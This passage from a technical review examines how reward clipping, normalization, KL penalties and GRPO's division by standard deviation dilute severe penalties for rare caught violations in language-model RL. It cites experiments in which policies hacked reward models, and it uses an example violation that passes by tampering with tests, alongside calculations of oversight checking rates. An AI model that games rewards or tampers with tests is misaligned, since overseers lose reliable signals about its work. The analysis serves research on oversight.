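A penalty's effect also depends on how the code averages the loss over tokens. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* compares a response of 10 tokens with one of 1,000. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives every token equal weight, while averaging within each response first gives each token of the short response 100 times the weight of each token of the long one.

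The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens within each response. If two caught violations both have an advantage of −2.65, each token in a 5,000-token response gets a hundredth of the weight of each token in a 50-token response. The Hugging Face documentation advises against this version because it favours longer responses when advantages are negative. TRL's default averages over all active tokens in the batch. *MiMo-V2.6* averages over the tokens of each prompt's group, which gives every token in a group the same weight and every prompt the same total weight.

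### The KL penalty and the optimizer

Libraries built around PPO tend to put the KL penalty in the reward, while those built around GRPO tend to put it in the loss. In TRL, the PPO trainer subtracts the penalty from the score with a weight of 0.05, according to Hugging Face, and the GRPO trainer adds a separate loss term with a default weight of 0.

OpenRLHF puts the KL penalty in the reward, with an initial weight of 0.01, unless the user chooses to put it in the loss. AReaL adds it to the rewards of individual tokens before calculating advantages. NeMo RL puts it in the loss, according to its GRPO guide. verl supports both options and turns both off by default, according to its *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, dated June 2025. The training objectives of *Magistral*, *Olmo 3* and *MiMo-V2.6* have no KL term.

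Where the KL penalty is applied matters when one score inflates the standard deviation. AReaL's batch-level normalization of advantages then shrinks the reward and the KL penalty together, while a GRPO trainer with a KL loss shrinks only the reward. Without a KL term, only the rewards in later batches can pull the policy back if a severe penalty also suppresses harmless behaviour.

By default, verl applies dual clip to high probability ratios, with c = 3, while TRL leaves its corresponding limit off. *MiMo-V2.6* starts with an allowed ratio range of 0.2 to 5.0 for both positive and negative advantages, masks tokens outside it, and adjusts the limits during training.

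Default optimizer settings limit the effect of any penalty that remains at this point. TRL and OpenRLHF both clip the gradient norm at 1.0. TRL keeps Adam's default (β₁, β₂) of (0.9, 0.999), which limits the step from an isolated gradient spike to 3.16 times the learning rate. OpenRLHF uses (0.9, 0.95), which lowers that limit to 0.45 times the learning rate.

OpenRLHF also supports Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes the update of each weight matrix, and Xiaomi used a variant of it for *MiMo-V2.6*. The length of a Muon step doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, so OpenRLHF advises users to turn gradient clipping off. Without clipping, a severe penalty can affect the direction of the steps for a long time. With a momentum of 0.95, a gradient 100 times the usual size takes about 90 steps to shrink to the usual size in Muon's running average. Xiaomi kept gradient clipping with a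 limit of 1.0, which shortens that period if ordinary gradients are close to the limit.

### The settings side by side

The last column gives the largest penalty before gradient clipping and the optimizer step. F is the raw penalty, G is the number of responses per prompt, and the other responses in the group score 0 unless the row lists different scores.

| System | Transformation | Default or published setting | Largest penalty one response can receive |
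|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Shifts all scores | Demonstrations average 0 | No published limit |
| Llama 2 | Logit, then whitening | Batches of 512 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Divides by group standard deviation | G = 16 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Olmo 3 | Subtracts group mean | No division | F(G − 1)/G |
| Magistral | Subtracts group mean, then standardizes over the minibatch | Minibatch of M responses | √(M(G − 1)/G) |
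| *MiMo-V2.6* | Resets confirmed cheats to 0 and subtracts group mean | G = 16 | 0.94 if all others pass; κ times that on flagged tokens |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | Clips raw scores | −5 to 5 | Raw score of −5 |
| trlX | Clips raw scores | −10 to 10 | Raw score of −10 |
| OpenRLHF | Clips raw scores; later steps depend on the algorithm | −10 to 10 | Raw score of −10 before normalization |
| TRL, PPO (Hugging Face) | Whitens advantages; reward whitening optional | Reward whitening off | √(N − 1) for any one of N tokens |
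| TRL, GRPO (Hugging Face) | Divides by group or batch standard deviation, or neither | Group, G = 8 | 2.65 |
| verl, GRPO | Divides by group standard deviation | On | √(G − 1) |
| AReaL (Zeng and colleagues) | Divides advantages by batch standard deviation | On | √(N − 1) for N responses of equal length |
| NeMo RL (NVIDIA) | Optional clamp; optional fixed advantages for flagged messages | Fixed advantages off | Equal to a reward of 0 with the clamp's default range; any chosen value for flagged messages |

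Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describe their models' behaviour at length in system cards and model reports, but they seldom disclose whether they clip rewards in training, which standard deviation they use, or how large a penalty they apply to a catastrophic response. The table therefore covers open models, open libraries and one OpenAI system from 2022. Current closed models may work quite differently.

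## Experiments on limiting extreme rewards

Since 2023, several groups have varied a cap on rewards, or a step with a similar purpose, and measured the effect on the trained model.

### Clipping and whitening in early PPO runs

In the experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model on 20,000 queries about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. With plain PPO, the reward climbed and the training loss settled, but neither human raters nor GPT-4 found the later responses better. The model had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, and its responses became longer and more predictable. The distribution of reward scores on a validation set stayed the same while training was stable, and developed a long tail only after the model collapsed into these patterns.

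The reward model had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. On a test prompt asking who the gymnast Zou Kai was, it scored a long biography with invented facts well above a shorter, correct one.

The researchers then tried several values of δ, the limit at which they clipped standardized scores. Clipping made training steadier, and the runs looked similar at first. Later, runs with looser limits moved further from the starting model and reached higher rewards, but the researchers warn that higher reward did not mean better responses in human evaluation. The run with a tight limit of δ = 0.3 was stable only for a while. Its reward, KL divergence and perplexity all kept rising, which the researchers took as a sign that it would also collapse with longer training.

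Clipping limits how strongly training reinforces an overrated response, but the response is still reinforced. That may be why the KL penalty stabilized training more than clipping did. Of the policy constraints the researchers compared, only penalties on KL divergence or entropy kept training stable for long. Their final recipe combined a KL penalty with normalization and clipping and ran steadily for 10,000 steps. They recommend a loose clip alongside other constraints, partly because the reward curve can't show which limit is best.

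Huang and colleagues tested whitening in their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with and without whitened rewards, and asked GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of these comparisons. Whitening lowered the win rate and made the summaries shorter. Longer summaries tended to win more often, and among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. Most of the drop in win rate therefore seems to be due to the shorter summaries.

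The whitening function itself may explain the shorter summaries. Suppose every summary has 30 tokens and a score of 3, and the KL penalties are negligible. The token rewards then have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Whitening with the mean added back raises the last token's reward from 3 to 5.5 and lowers every other token's reward from 0 to −0.09. Ten extra tokens then lower the total reward about as much as losing half a point of raw score. This effect doesn't require extreme scores, so the comparison is weak evidence of how whitening affects a catastrophe penalty.

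Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs did exploit the reward model. Their policies ran words together without spaces and reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both earned a higher total reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time.

### Ceilings, floors and bounded rewards

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct experimental case for bounded rewards. They trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model picked the better of two test responses about 70% of the time. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the trained model's responses with those of the supervised model that PPO training started from.

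One experiment capped the reward, for example by replacing r with min(r, 5.0). Lower caps reduced the reward and raised the win rate, as did increasing the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1. The experiment set no lower limit on the reward, so a score of −1,000 would have passed through unchanged.

Fu and colleagues then compared several ways of reshaping the reward. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and r_ref is the score of a response from the reference model. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, and are corrected for length. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation.

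| Method | Reward used in training | What a score of −1,000 becomes | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no PPO | none | not applicable | 50% | 4.6 |
| Unshaped | r | −1,000 | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Meanstd | (r − μ)/s | −(1,000 + μ)/s | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clip | clip(r, μ − s, μ + s) | μ − s | 0% | 1.3 |
| Minmax | r rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest scores so far | 0 | 67.0% | 4.9 |
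| LSC | log σ(r − 85th percentile of r_ref) | about −1,000 | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref), averaged over ten references | 0 | 70.8% | 5.1 |

Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward (PAR). The reward rises steeply around the reference score and levels off above it, so raising an already high score adds little reward.

Clip also limits the reward tightly, but it failed completely, probably because its limits move with the policy. As the model learns to exploit the reward model, μ rises and the upper limit rises with it, so even more overrated responses still earn extra reward. PAR and the fixed ceilings don't move in this way.

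PAR's advantage may also come partly from the KL penalty. When a response already scores 5 above the reference, one more point adds only 0.004 to PAR's reward. At the KL weight of 0.005 used in these runs, the extra point would multiply the response's odds under the optimal policy by 2.3, compared with exp(200) for unshaped rewards. PAR thus makes the same KL penalty far stronger at high scores, and the experiment with larger KL weights showed that a stronger penalty helps.

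LSC is the most relevant method in the table for an overseer using a severe penalty, because it limits high scores and leaves very low ones almost unchanged. In Fu and colleagues' runs, it did not stop reward and win rate from diverging, but the final model stayed close to the supervised model, whereas PPO without reward shaping ruined the model.

A ceiling on rewards reduces how often an overseer has to check responses to deter violations, but a floor increases it. Suppose that an honest response scores exactly at the reference level, an uncaught violation scores 1 point higher, and a caught one scores −1,000. With unshaped rewards, violations and honest responses have the same expected reward when the overseer checks 0.1% of responses. LSC lowers this break-even rate to 0.04%, because it shrinks the gain from a violation to 0.38 and keeps the penalty. PAR shrinks the gain to 0.23, but its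 floor limits the penalty to 0.5, so the overseer has to check 32% of responses. The rate under PAR falls as honest responses score higher. If they score 3 points above the reference, a violation that scores 1 point more gains only 0.03, and the break-even rate is 3%.

Fu and colleagues give another argument for bounded rewards, which also applies to low scores. PPO trains its value function by minimizing squared errors, and large rewards make the training targets noisier. An unexpected reward of −1,000 would produce an error of about 1,000, so leaving out the floor makes the value function harder to train. PAR made less difference in GRPO, which has no value function.

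The benefit also depended on the model. In further PPO runs on a dialogue dataset, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when trained with unshaped rewards, while PAR kept the Llama model's win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without PAR. Where PAR helped, it mainly kept the model from getting worse after its best checkpoint and did little to improve that checkpoint.

### Corrupted and unreliable scores in group-relative training

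GRPO-style training limits each advantage anyway, so the more recent studies concentrate on how one bad score affects the other responses in its group. Li and colleagues developed RoVR-GSPO, a variant of the algorithm behind Qwen3, to limit this effect. It replaces the group mean with an estimate that resists outliers. It then passes each response's distance u from that centre through

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

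which never exceeds κ in size, and divides by the root mean square of the results.

They tested the reward side of this method on 5,000 groups of 16 saved scores from a mathematics run. In each group they raised or lowered one score by up to 16 standard deviations, or about 18.6 points. At the largest shift, the divisor in ordinary group normalization grew 27-fold, and the other 15 responses kept only 3.6% of the original contrast between their advantages. The robust centre alone did no better, preserving 3.5% of the contrast. Adding the bounded map with κ = 1 limited the divisor's growth to 1.9-fold and preserved 52% of the contrast.

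The bounded map weakens the penalty only slightly. In a typical group from this test, the formulas give a response lowered by 18.6 points an advantage of about −3.4 with the map, compared with about −3.7 under ordinary normalization. An overseer who has to normalize by group would be better off with the map, because penalizing one response would no longer erase most of what the model could learn from the others. But the severity of the penalty still makes almost no difference, since the map turns a penalty of 2 into 0.89 and a penalty of 1,000 into 1.

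This test used saved scores, and no model was trained on the corrupted ones. In the training runs, which had no added corruption, RoVR-GSPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.0 percentage points with a learned reward model. It raised accuracy by 2.1 points with an answer checker, whose scores have no extremes to correct, so some of the benefit must come from something other than correcting extreme scores. The method also changes how the algorithm calculates probability ratios, and the reward changes alone added 1.0 point with the learned reward model. Two thirds of that point came from solving, on average, one more of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

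STAR-GRPO, by Tian and colleagues, uses a second score and gives a response less weight if its training score is much higher. The first experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model that had a different vocabulary. A fault in the code passed the policy's token IDs to the reward model without converting them, so the reward model scored different text from what the policy had written. Under ordinary GRPO, the policy learned to exploit the fault. Its score rose from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 of a reference answer, and its responses grew to the 2,048-token limit.

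STAR-GRPO trained on correctly decoded text, with scores squeezed smoothly into the range −10 to 10, and used the faulty score only to judge reliability. The score for the decoded text rose by 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 points in a control run that used ordinary GRPO on the same squeezed scores. The control run also produced much shorter responses. Each method was run only once, and the two averaged the loss differently, but most of the protection seems to have come from scoring the correctly decoded text.

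The second experiment is more favourable to STAR-GRPO. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers against a rubric. A Gemini model gave a second opinion without seeing the rubric, and a Claude model that took no part in training evaluated the results. Compared with GRPO, STAR-GRPO lowered the training judge's score slightly, from 0.564 to 0.549, and raised the independent judge's score from 0.271 to 0.317. It also reduced the share of rubric points credited by the training judge but not by the independent judge, from 24.6% to 22.0%.

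The weight in this experiment was

w = exp( −2 max(0, D/0.1 − 1.645) )

where D is the training score minus the second score, both between 0 and 1. If the training judge gives an answer 0.9 and the second judge gives it 0.1, w is about 0.000003 and the answer has almost no influence on training. If the second score is the higher one, the answer keeps its full weight. The method therefore discounts suspiciously high scores and leaves low ones alone.

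Discounting a score is much weaker than imposing a penalty. If only the second judge notices a violation, the violation loses its reward but receives no negative advantage. Training still reinforces the violations that the second judge misses, so on average it reinforces violating at any detection rate below 100%. An alarm keeps its full weight if it lowers the training score itself, but STAR-GRPO limits every advantage to between −1 and 1.

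### When the extreme score is a true alarm

The case for capping rewards is that extreme scores in these experiments usually came from the policy learning to write responses that the reward model overrated. These errors become more common during training because they are rewarded. A cap reduces that incentive, and the results from Fu and colleagues are good evidence for using one, provided it stays fixed.

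Mistakenly low scores don't multiply in the same way, and there is far less evidence about them. None of these studies trained a model with a correct, rare and severe negative score. Li and colleagues sharply lowered some scores, but they treated the changes as errors, averaged the results with those for raised scores, and trained no model on them. Huang and colleagues gave −1 to every summary without a proper ending. That penalty was correct but mild, and the overseer never missed a case. Their models' summaries did end properly, but supervised training had already taught the models to do this.

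A cap uses only the size of a score, so it treats correct and mistaken penalties of the same size alike. Tian and colleagues prove a related result for inflated scores: any distribution of scores an observer sees could have come from either an honest scorer or an inflated one. The same reasoning applies to scores that are too low. A −1,000 from a broken checker is identical to a −1,000 from a sound one, so an engineer who wants to treat them differently needs other information, such as how often each checker has been wrong.

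Severe penalties hurt honest responses when the checker raises false alarms, but a cap may not reduce the average loss. If the checker wrongly flags a share f of the honest responses it inspects, honest responses lose pfF on average, where p is the checking rate and F the penalty. At the break-even rate, pF equals (1 − p)g, where g is the gain from an unchecked violation, so the loss is f(1 − p)g, which is never more than fg. With g = 1 and f = 1%, honest responses lose about 0.009 each at F = 10 and 0.010 at F = 1,000. The smaller penalty barely reduces the loss because the overseer has to check more often to deter the same violation.

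The frequency of false alarms does change. In batches of 1,024 honest responses, the overseer with F = 10 raises about one false alarm per batch. With F = 1,000, it raises one in roughly every 98 batches, but that one can dominate the update. Training is more stable with many small errors than with a few very large ones.

This is harder because catastrophes are rare. If one response in a thousand is a violation and the checker wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, about ten of every eleven flags are false, even if the checker recognizes every violation it inspects. For most of its −1,000 scores to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one honest response in a thousand.

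## Experiments on removing the division by the standard deviation

In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation σ cancels a penalty's severity, but engineers can leave this step out. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models with and without it. Most wanted better reasoning models and used ordinary rewards, so their results mainly concern the division's other effects.

### The two criticisms behind Dr. GRPO

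The best-known version without the division is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed. They were looking at DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained base model. Its responses grew longer throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspected that GRPO's formula caused part of the growth. The formula divides twice. If response i has |oᵢ| tokens, the gradient of each token gets the weight

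(1/|oᵢ|) × (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

They first object that dividing by σ gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They note that standardizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually over a whole batch, so that every question has the same divisor.

The second criticism is that dividing by length penalizes longer failed attempts less per token and, among right answers, favours short ones. Liu and colleagues found the same division in the PPO code of five open projects, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, although PPO's formula does not include it. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

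Dr. GRPO removes both divisions and gives each token the weight

(rᵢ − mean(r)) / L

where L is a constant, such as the maximum response length.

An experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after it levelled off. On five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A comparison on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave a similar result.

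Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 (43.3%), up from 16.7% before training. The score depends on the whole recipe, including the training questions and the prompt template, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new formula alone.

### Separating length from the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO drops both divisions at once, so its results don't show which one mattered. The effect on length probably comes from the length division, since σ is the same for every response in a group, regardless of length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this with a different training method that also spreads each response's advantage over its tokens. Models trained on right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than models trained only on right ones, as one would expect if long wrong answers are penalized less than short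 ones. However, training on wrong answers may lengthen responses for other reasons.

Correcting the length division doesn't seem to change much else. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone. The researchers repeated the comparison with the corrected algorithm because they worried that the length division had distorted it, and they found the same trends.

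Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, changed GRPO's divisions by length and by σ one at a time. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps with groups of eight. One variant divided by a constant instead of the length, and Dr. GRPO also dropped σ. Two others changed the baseline or the divisor in different ways. Averaged over two seeds, the four variants scored between 49.7% and 53.7%, while two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored highest, with 52.9% and 54.4%, but one run of standard GRPO scored 52.6%, so the advantage could easily be chance.

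### Where the division did harm

The largest effect of removing σ alone comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. It trained Qwen3-4B on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, with a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. In some runs the model also had to predict what it would observe next. It earned a small bonus when its predictions improved from one step to the next and lost the same amount when they got worse. These are the success rates, averaged over the last six evaluations of each run:

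| | Divided by σ | Not divided |
|---|---|---|
| With prediction bonus | 1.0% | 51.6% |
| Without bonus | 49.5% | 52.6% |

With both the bonus and the division, the success rate reached 34% at step 25 and fell to zero by step 85. By then the model had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. It predicted its observations perfectly and used up all 50 moves without finishing a task.

When all four attempts at a task failed, the bonus largely determined the advantages, and dividing by σ increased them from about 0.1 to between 5 and 9. Bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced equally large advantages, and all three runs collapsed. Discarding the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but the success rate ended at only 39.6%. Removing the division did not help a run that had already collapsed, and its success rate stayed at 0% for the next 11 evaluations.

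The other three cells of the table are too close to rank, since each average has a standard error of about 3.4 points and comes from one seed. But a later evaluation on 140 games suggested that the division hurts even without the bonus. The run with neither the division nor the bonus succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with an average of 44.1% for three runs with the division and no bonus.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a less visible kind of damage. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search dated news articles and forecast events. The reward was a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they report their honest probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence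 in the wrong outcome.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and a model raises its forecast from 80% to 81%. Its score improves by about 0.008 if the event happens and worsens by about 0.032 if it doesn't. The loss is four times as large but a quarter as likely, so without dividing by σ, the two cancel on average and training doesn't move the forecast. But all the forecasts in a group are for the same event and share its outcome, and their scores are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by σ removes this difference, so a slightly higher forecast gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't. Since the event is four times as likely to happen as not, training then pushes the forecast towards certainty.

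Of two models rewarded with a logarithmic score, the one trained with division by the standard deviation got a Brier score of 0.779 and the one trained without it got 0.687 (lower is better). The model had scored 0.731 before training, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. With the Brier score as the reward, the results were 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. About half of this gap comes from invalid outputs, which count as the worst possible forecast. The model trained with the division produced 121 of them in 3,188 attempts, and the other model produced 3. Within each pair, the models did not differ significantly in how often the outcome they rated most likely was correct. The division mainly made the models overconfident. Ye and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes, it can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

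Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, attribute the problem with dividing by σ in ordinary chat to noise in the reward model. They treat each score as true quality plus a random error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the true quality of eight responses has a standard deviation of 2, dividing by σ leaves errors of about a quarter of a standard unit. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.1, the errors grow to nearly a full unit. The model then learns as much from a group whose scores differ mostly by chance as from one with real differences in quality.

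Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6% and its win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. The gains on AlpacaEval were similar when the reward also favoured varied responses. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics with an exact 0/1 checker.

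Removing the division can have a large effect even when answers are checked exactly. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with an average accuracy of 85% without the division and 60% with it. A model with 3 billion parameters ended with 84% without it and 86% with it. The paper concludes that the division generally hurts, but the larger model's results don't support this.

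### The case for an adaptive step

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, make the most developed argument for keeping the division, which they regard as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. Gradient ascent can safely take long steps where the objective curves little, but long steps overshoot where it curves sharply. If the model solves a prompt with probability s, the variance of its 0/1 reward is s(1 − s), and they prove that the curvature is at most a constant times this variance. The variance is 0.25 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 0.01 for one that it solves 99% of the time. Dividing by σ doubles the gradient on the first prompt and multiplies it by about ten on the second, where a longer step is safe.

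Ge and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation σ speeds up convergence if the average σ over prompts and training steps is below 0.4. (The maximum for 0/1 rewards is 0.5.) The proof assumes a simplified policy, exact gradients, one correct answer to each question, and no interference between prompts. Real training violates all of these assumptions to some extent, so they separately checked the proof's main link, between reward variance and curvature. Across prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.41 with an estimate of curvature from the same moment in training and almost none with estimates from other moments.

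They also compared the group's σ, one σ for the whole batch, and no division, with three seeds for each. The first three rows give final accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the last row gives accuracy on the training questions, averaged over three late evaluations, for a model with 7 billion:

| Task | Group σ | Batch σ | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, easier part | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
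| Grade-school mathematics, harder part | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| Competition mathematics, level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Competition mathematics, levels 1–5 (7B) | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 2.1 to 4.2 points higher with division by the group's standard deviation than without it. Every method used the learning rate that worked best without the division, so the choice of learning rate did not favor the division. Results also varied slightly less between seeds with the division, though three seeds are too few to show that it made training more stable. The division made no difference for the larger model. That model could already solve 68% of its training questions at the start, so few groups contained both right and wrong answers. When Ge and colleagues trained it on harder questions and tested it on a different competition, it scored about 6 points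 higher with the division, but they ran each method only once.

Dividing by σ acts as an adaptive step, changing how far training moves on a prompt but not the direction, only if σ is the same every time the prompt comes up. In the forecasting example, σ depends on whether the event happened, and with rare checks it depends on whether the overseer looked. Dividing each group by its own σ then changes the relative weight of the outcomes and can reverse the average direction of training. The proof by Ge and colleagues avoids this because it uses one fixed reward for each response and the exact σ of each prompt.

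### One divisor for the whole batch

A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the scale of the advantages steady and treats all prompts alike. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, recommend subtracting the group mean and then dividing this way. They compared common techniques on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in batches of 128 prompts with eight responses each. This normalization, combined with averaging the loss over all tokens, did better on six mathematics benchmarks than GRPO and its popular variant DAPO.

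They also found that removing the division by σ made training more stable and effective on easy questions, where most answers in a group get the same reward. Ge and colleagues found the reverse on their easier grade-school questions. The models and training settings differ too much to say which result is more typical.

*Tricks or Traps?* also reports that whole-batch normalization improved models more steadily when rewards had a larger scale. If the larger scale only moves the two reward values further apart, standardized advantages don't change, so the difference may be due to variation between runs.

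*Magistral* (2025) reports no significant difference in benchmark scores or the growth of response length between dividing by the minibatch's standard deviation, dividing by the group's, and not dividing at all. Mistral chose the minibatch's standard deviation because the group's had been criticised for giving more weight to very easy and very hard questions.

When training uses Adam, dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation should give results only slightly different from not dividing at all. A divisor shared by all prompts mostly changes the overall scale of the gradient, and Adam largely cancels that change.

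### Why the results differ

The type of reward explains much of the disagreement. With exact 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of about 1.5. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, with starting difficulties taken from real mathematics problems. With groups of eight, the division raised the share of the gradient that went to the easiest and hardest prompts from 14.3% to 17.0%. Graded rewards have no such limit, because their standard deviation can be arbitrarily small. In the ALFWorld runs, the division enlarged some advantages more than fiftyfold.

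A small σ can also indicate different things. In the experiments by Ge and colleagues, it indicated prompts where a longer step was safe, and in those by Li and colleagues, groups whose responses differed mostly by chance. In ALFWorld, it indicated groups in which every attempt had failed. When the prediction bonus there was replaced with random rewards of the same variance, which the model couldn't exploit, success fell to 23.4% but did not collapse completely. The division therefore did harm by amplifying noise as well as rewards the model could exploit.

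Noise doesn't always matter this much. When Hou reversed a random 10% of the grader's verdicts, GRPO models still reached 42.1% and 45.9% on the test questions, compared with 44.4% for an exact grader and 18.3% before training. Adam's insensitivity to the overall scale of the gradient explains this better than Hou's argument that dividing by σ exactly cancels the reversals, because on average they only shrink and shift the reward. On a question that the model answers correctly half the time, the reversals leave σ unchanged but shrink the average gap between right and wrong answers by 20%, so dividing by σ doesn't restore the gap. It also helps that most groups in these runs contained both right and wrong answers, a difference that random errors don't drown out over many steps.

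Model size alone explains little of why the division helped on some tasks and hurt on others. At 1.5 billion parameters, it lowered the Countdown score by 25 points but raised scores on the tasks in the table above by a few points. Both differences shrank or disappeared with a larger model, perhaps because a stronger model produces fewer groups with mixed rewards.

The result can also depend on the length of the run. Ge and colleagues saw no difference in the first 100 iterations. On the harder grade-school questions, dividing by the standard deviation scored about 7 points higher than not dividing by iteration 300, and 3 points higher at the end. Hou stopped after 80 steps, when every variant was still changing. Someone who stopped the first ALFWorld run at step 25 would have concluded that the prediction bonus worked.

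### Severe penalties without the division

In the ALFWorld experiments, changing the size of a signal tenfold made no difference to training when that signal accounted for most of the variation in a group, as the formulas predict. The signal was a tiny bonus, but the same algebra applies to an enormous penalty.

The forecasting runs come closer to Becker's bargain, in which a rare large loss has to balance many small gains. A proper scoring rule depends on this balance, because the occasional heavy loss for a confident mistake keeps a forecaster from claiming certainty. Dividing by σ made the heavy losses count no more than the small gains, and the models became overconfident. Leaving out the division restored much of the balance, which is good evidence that removing it lets the size of a loss influence what a model learns. A caught violation is a different case, though, because all 16 forecasts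 in a group faced the same surprising outcome. A caught violation usually shares its group with violations the overseer didn't catch, and its penalty raises their advantages.

The penalties in these experiments were also mild. Ignoring small penalties for format, a centred advantage can't exceed 1 in size with 0/1 rewards, 2 with the Brier score, or 6.9 with the logarithmic score as Ye and colleagues used it. In ALFWorld the limit is about 10. If one response in a group of eight scores −1,000 and the other seven score 0, its centred advantage is −875. Training stayed stable without the division in these runs, but that is little evidence that it would stay stable with an advantage a hundred times larger.

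Noise could also be a reason to keep the division, because dividing by σ shrinks very large errors. Results in the chat experiments by Li and colleagues improved without the division because σ had been enlarging small errors. But if a faulty checker gives a harmless response −1,000, GRPO limits the advantage to −2.65 in a group of eight, whereas an advantage that is only centred grows in proportion to the error.

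The step-size argument for dividing by σ also becomes stronger as penalties grow. If violations score −F and honest responses score 0, the expected reward curves F times as sharply as with a penalty of 1, so plain gradient ascent needs a step size 1/F as large. Dividing by σ makes this reduction automatically. Without it, the reduction has to come from a lower learning rate, gradient clipping or Adam, and clipping and Adam also limit the penalty's influence, each in a different way. None of these experiments included a penalty large enough to test whether training would stay stable under those limits, or how much they would reduce the penalty's influence.

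## Experiments that keep the penalty separate from the ordinary reward

Besides dropping the division by σ, another way to preserve a severe penalty is to normalize it separately from the task reward and then combine the two. Researchers have tried this on language models, simulated driving and robot arms, mostly to balance several ordinary goals.

### The shared divisor

The earlier group of eight has three wrong answers, four right ones and one violation, which here passes by tampering with the tests. The task reward R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The overseer catches the violation and records a safety cost C of 1 for it and 0 for the other seven. The usual approach subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and trains on the result, S = R − λC, with GRPO. The weight λ is the severity of the penalty.

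Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out what normalization does to that weight. Let σ_R, σ_C and σ_S be the group's standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the combined score. Let Z_R and Z_C be the reward and the cost, each standardized on its own. Since R − mean(R) = σ_R Z_R, and likewise for the cost, GRPO's advantage equals

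A = (σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S) Z_C

The effective weight of the cost is therefore λσ_C/σ_S, and σ_S itself grows with λ. In the example group:

| λ | Effective weight of the cost | Effective weight of the task reward | Advantage of the caught violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.15 | −2.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.0015 | −2.65 |

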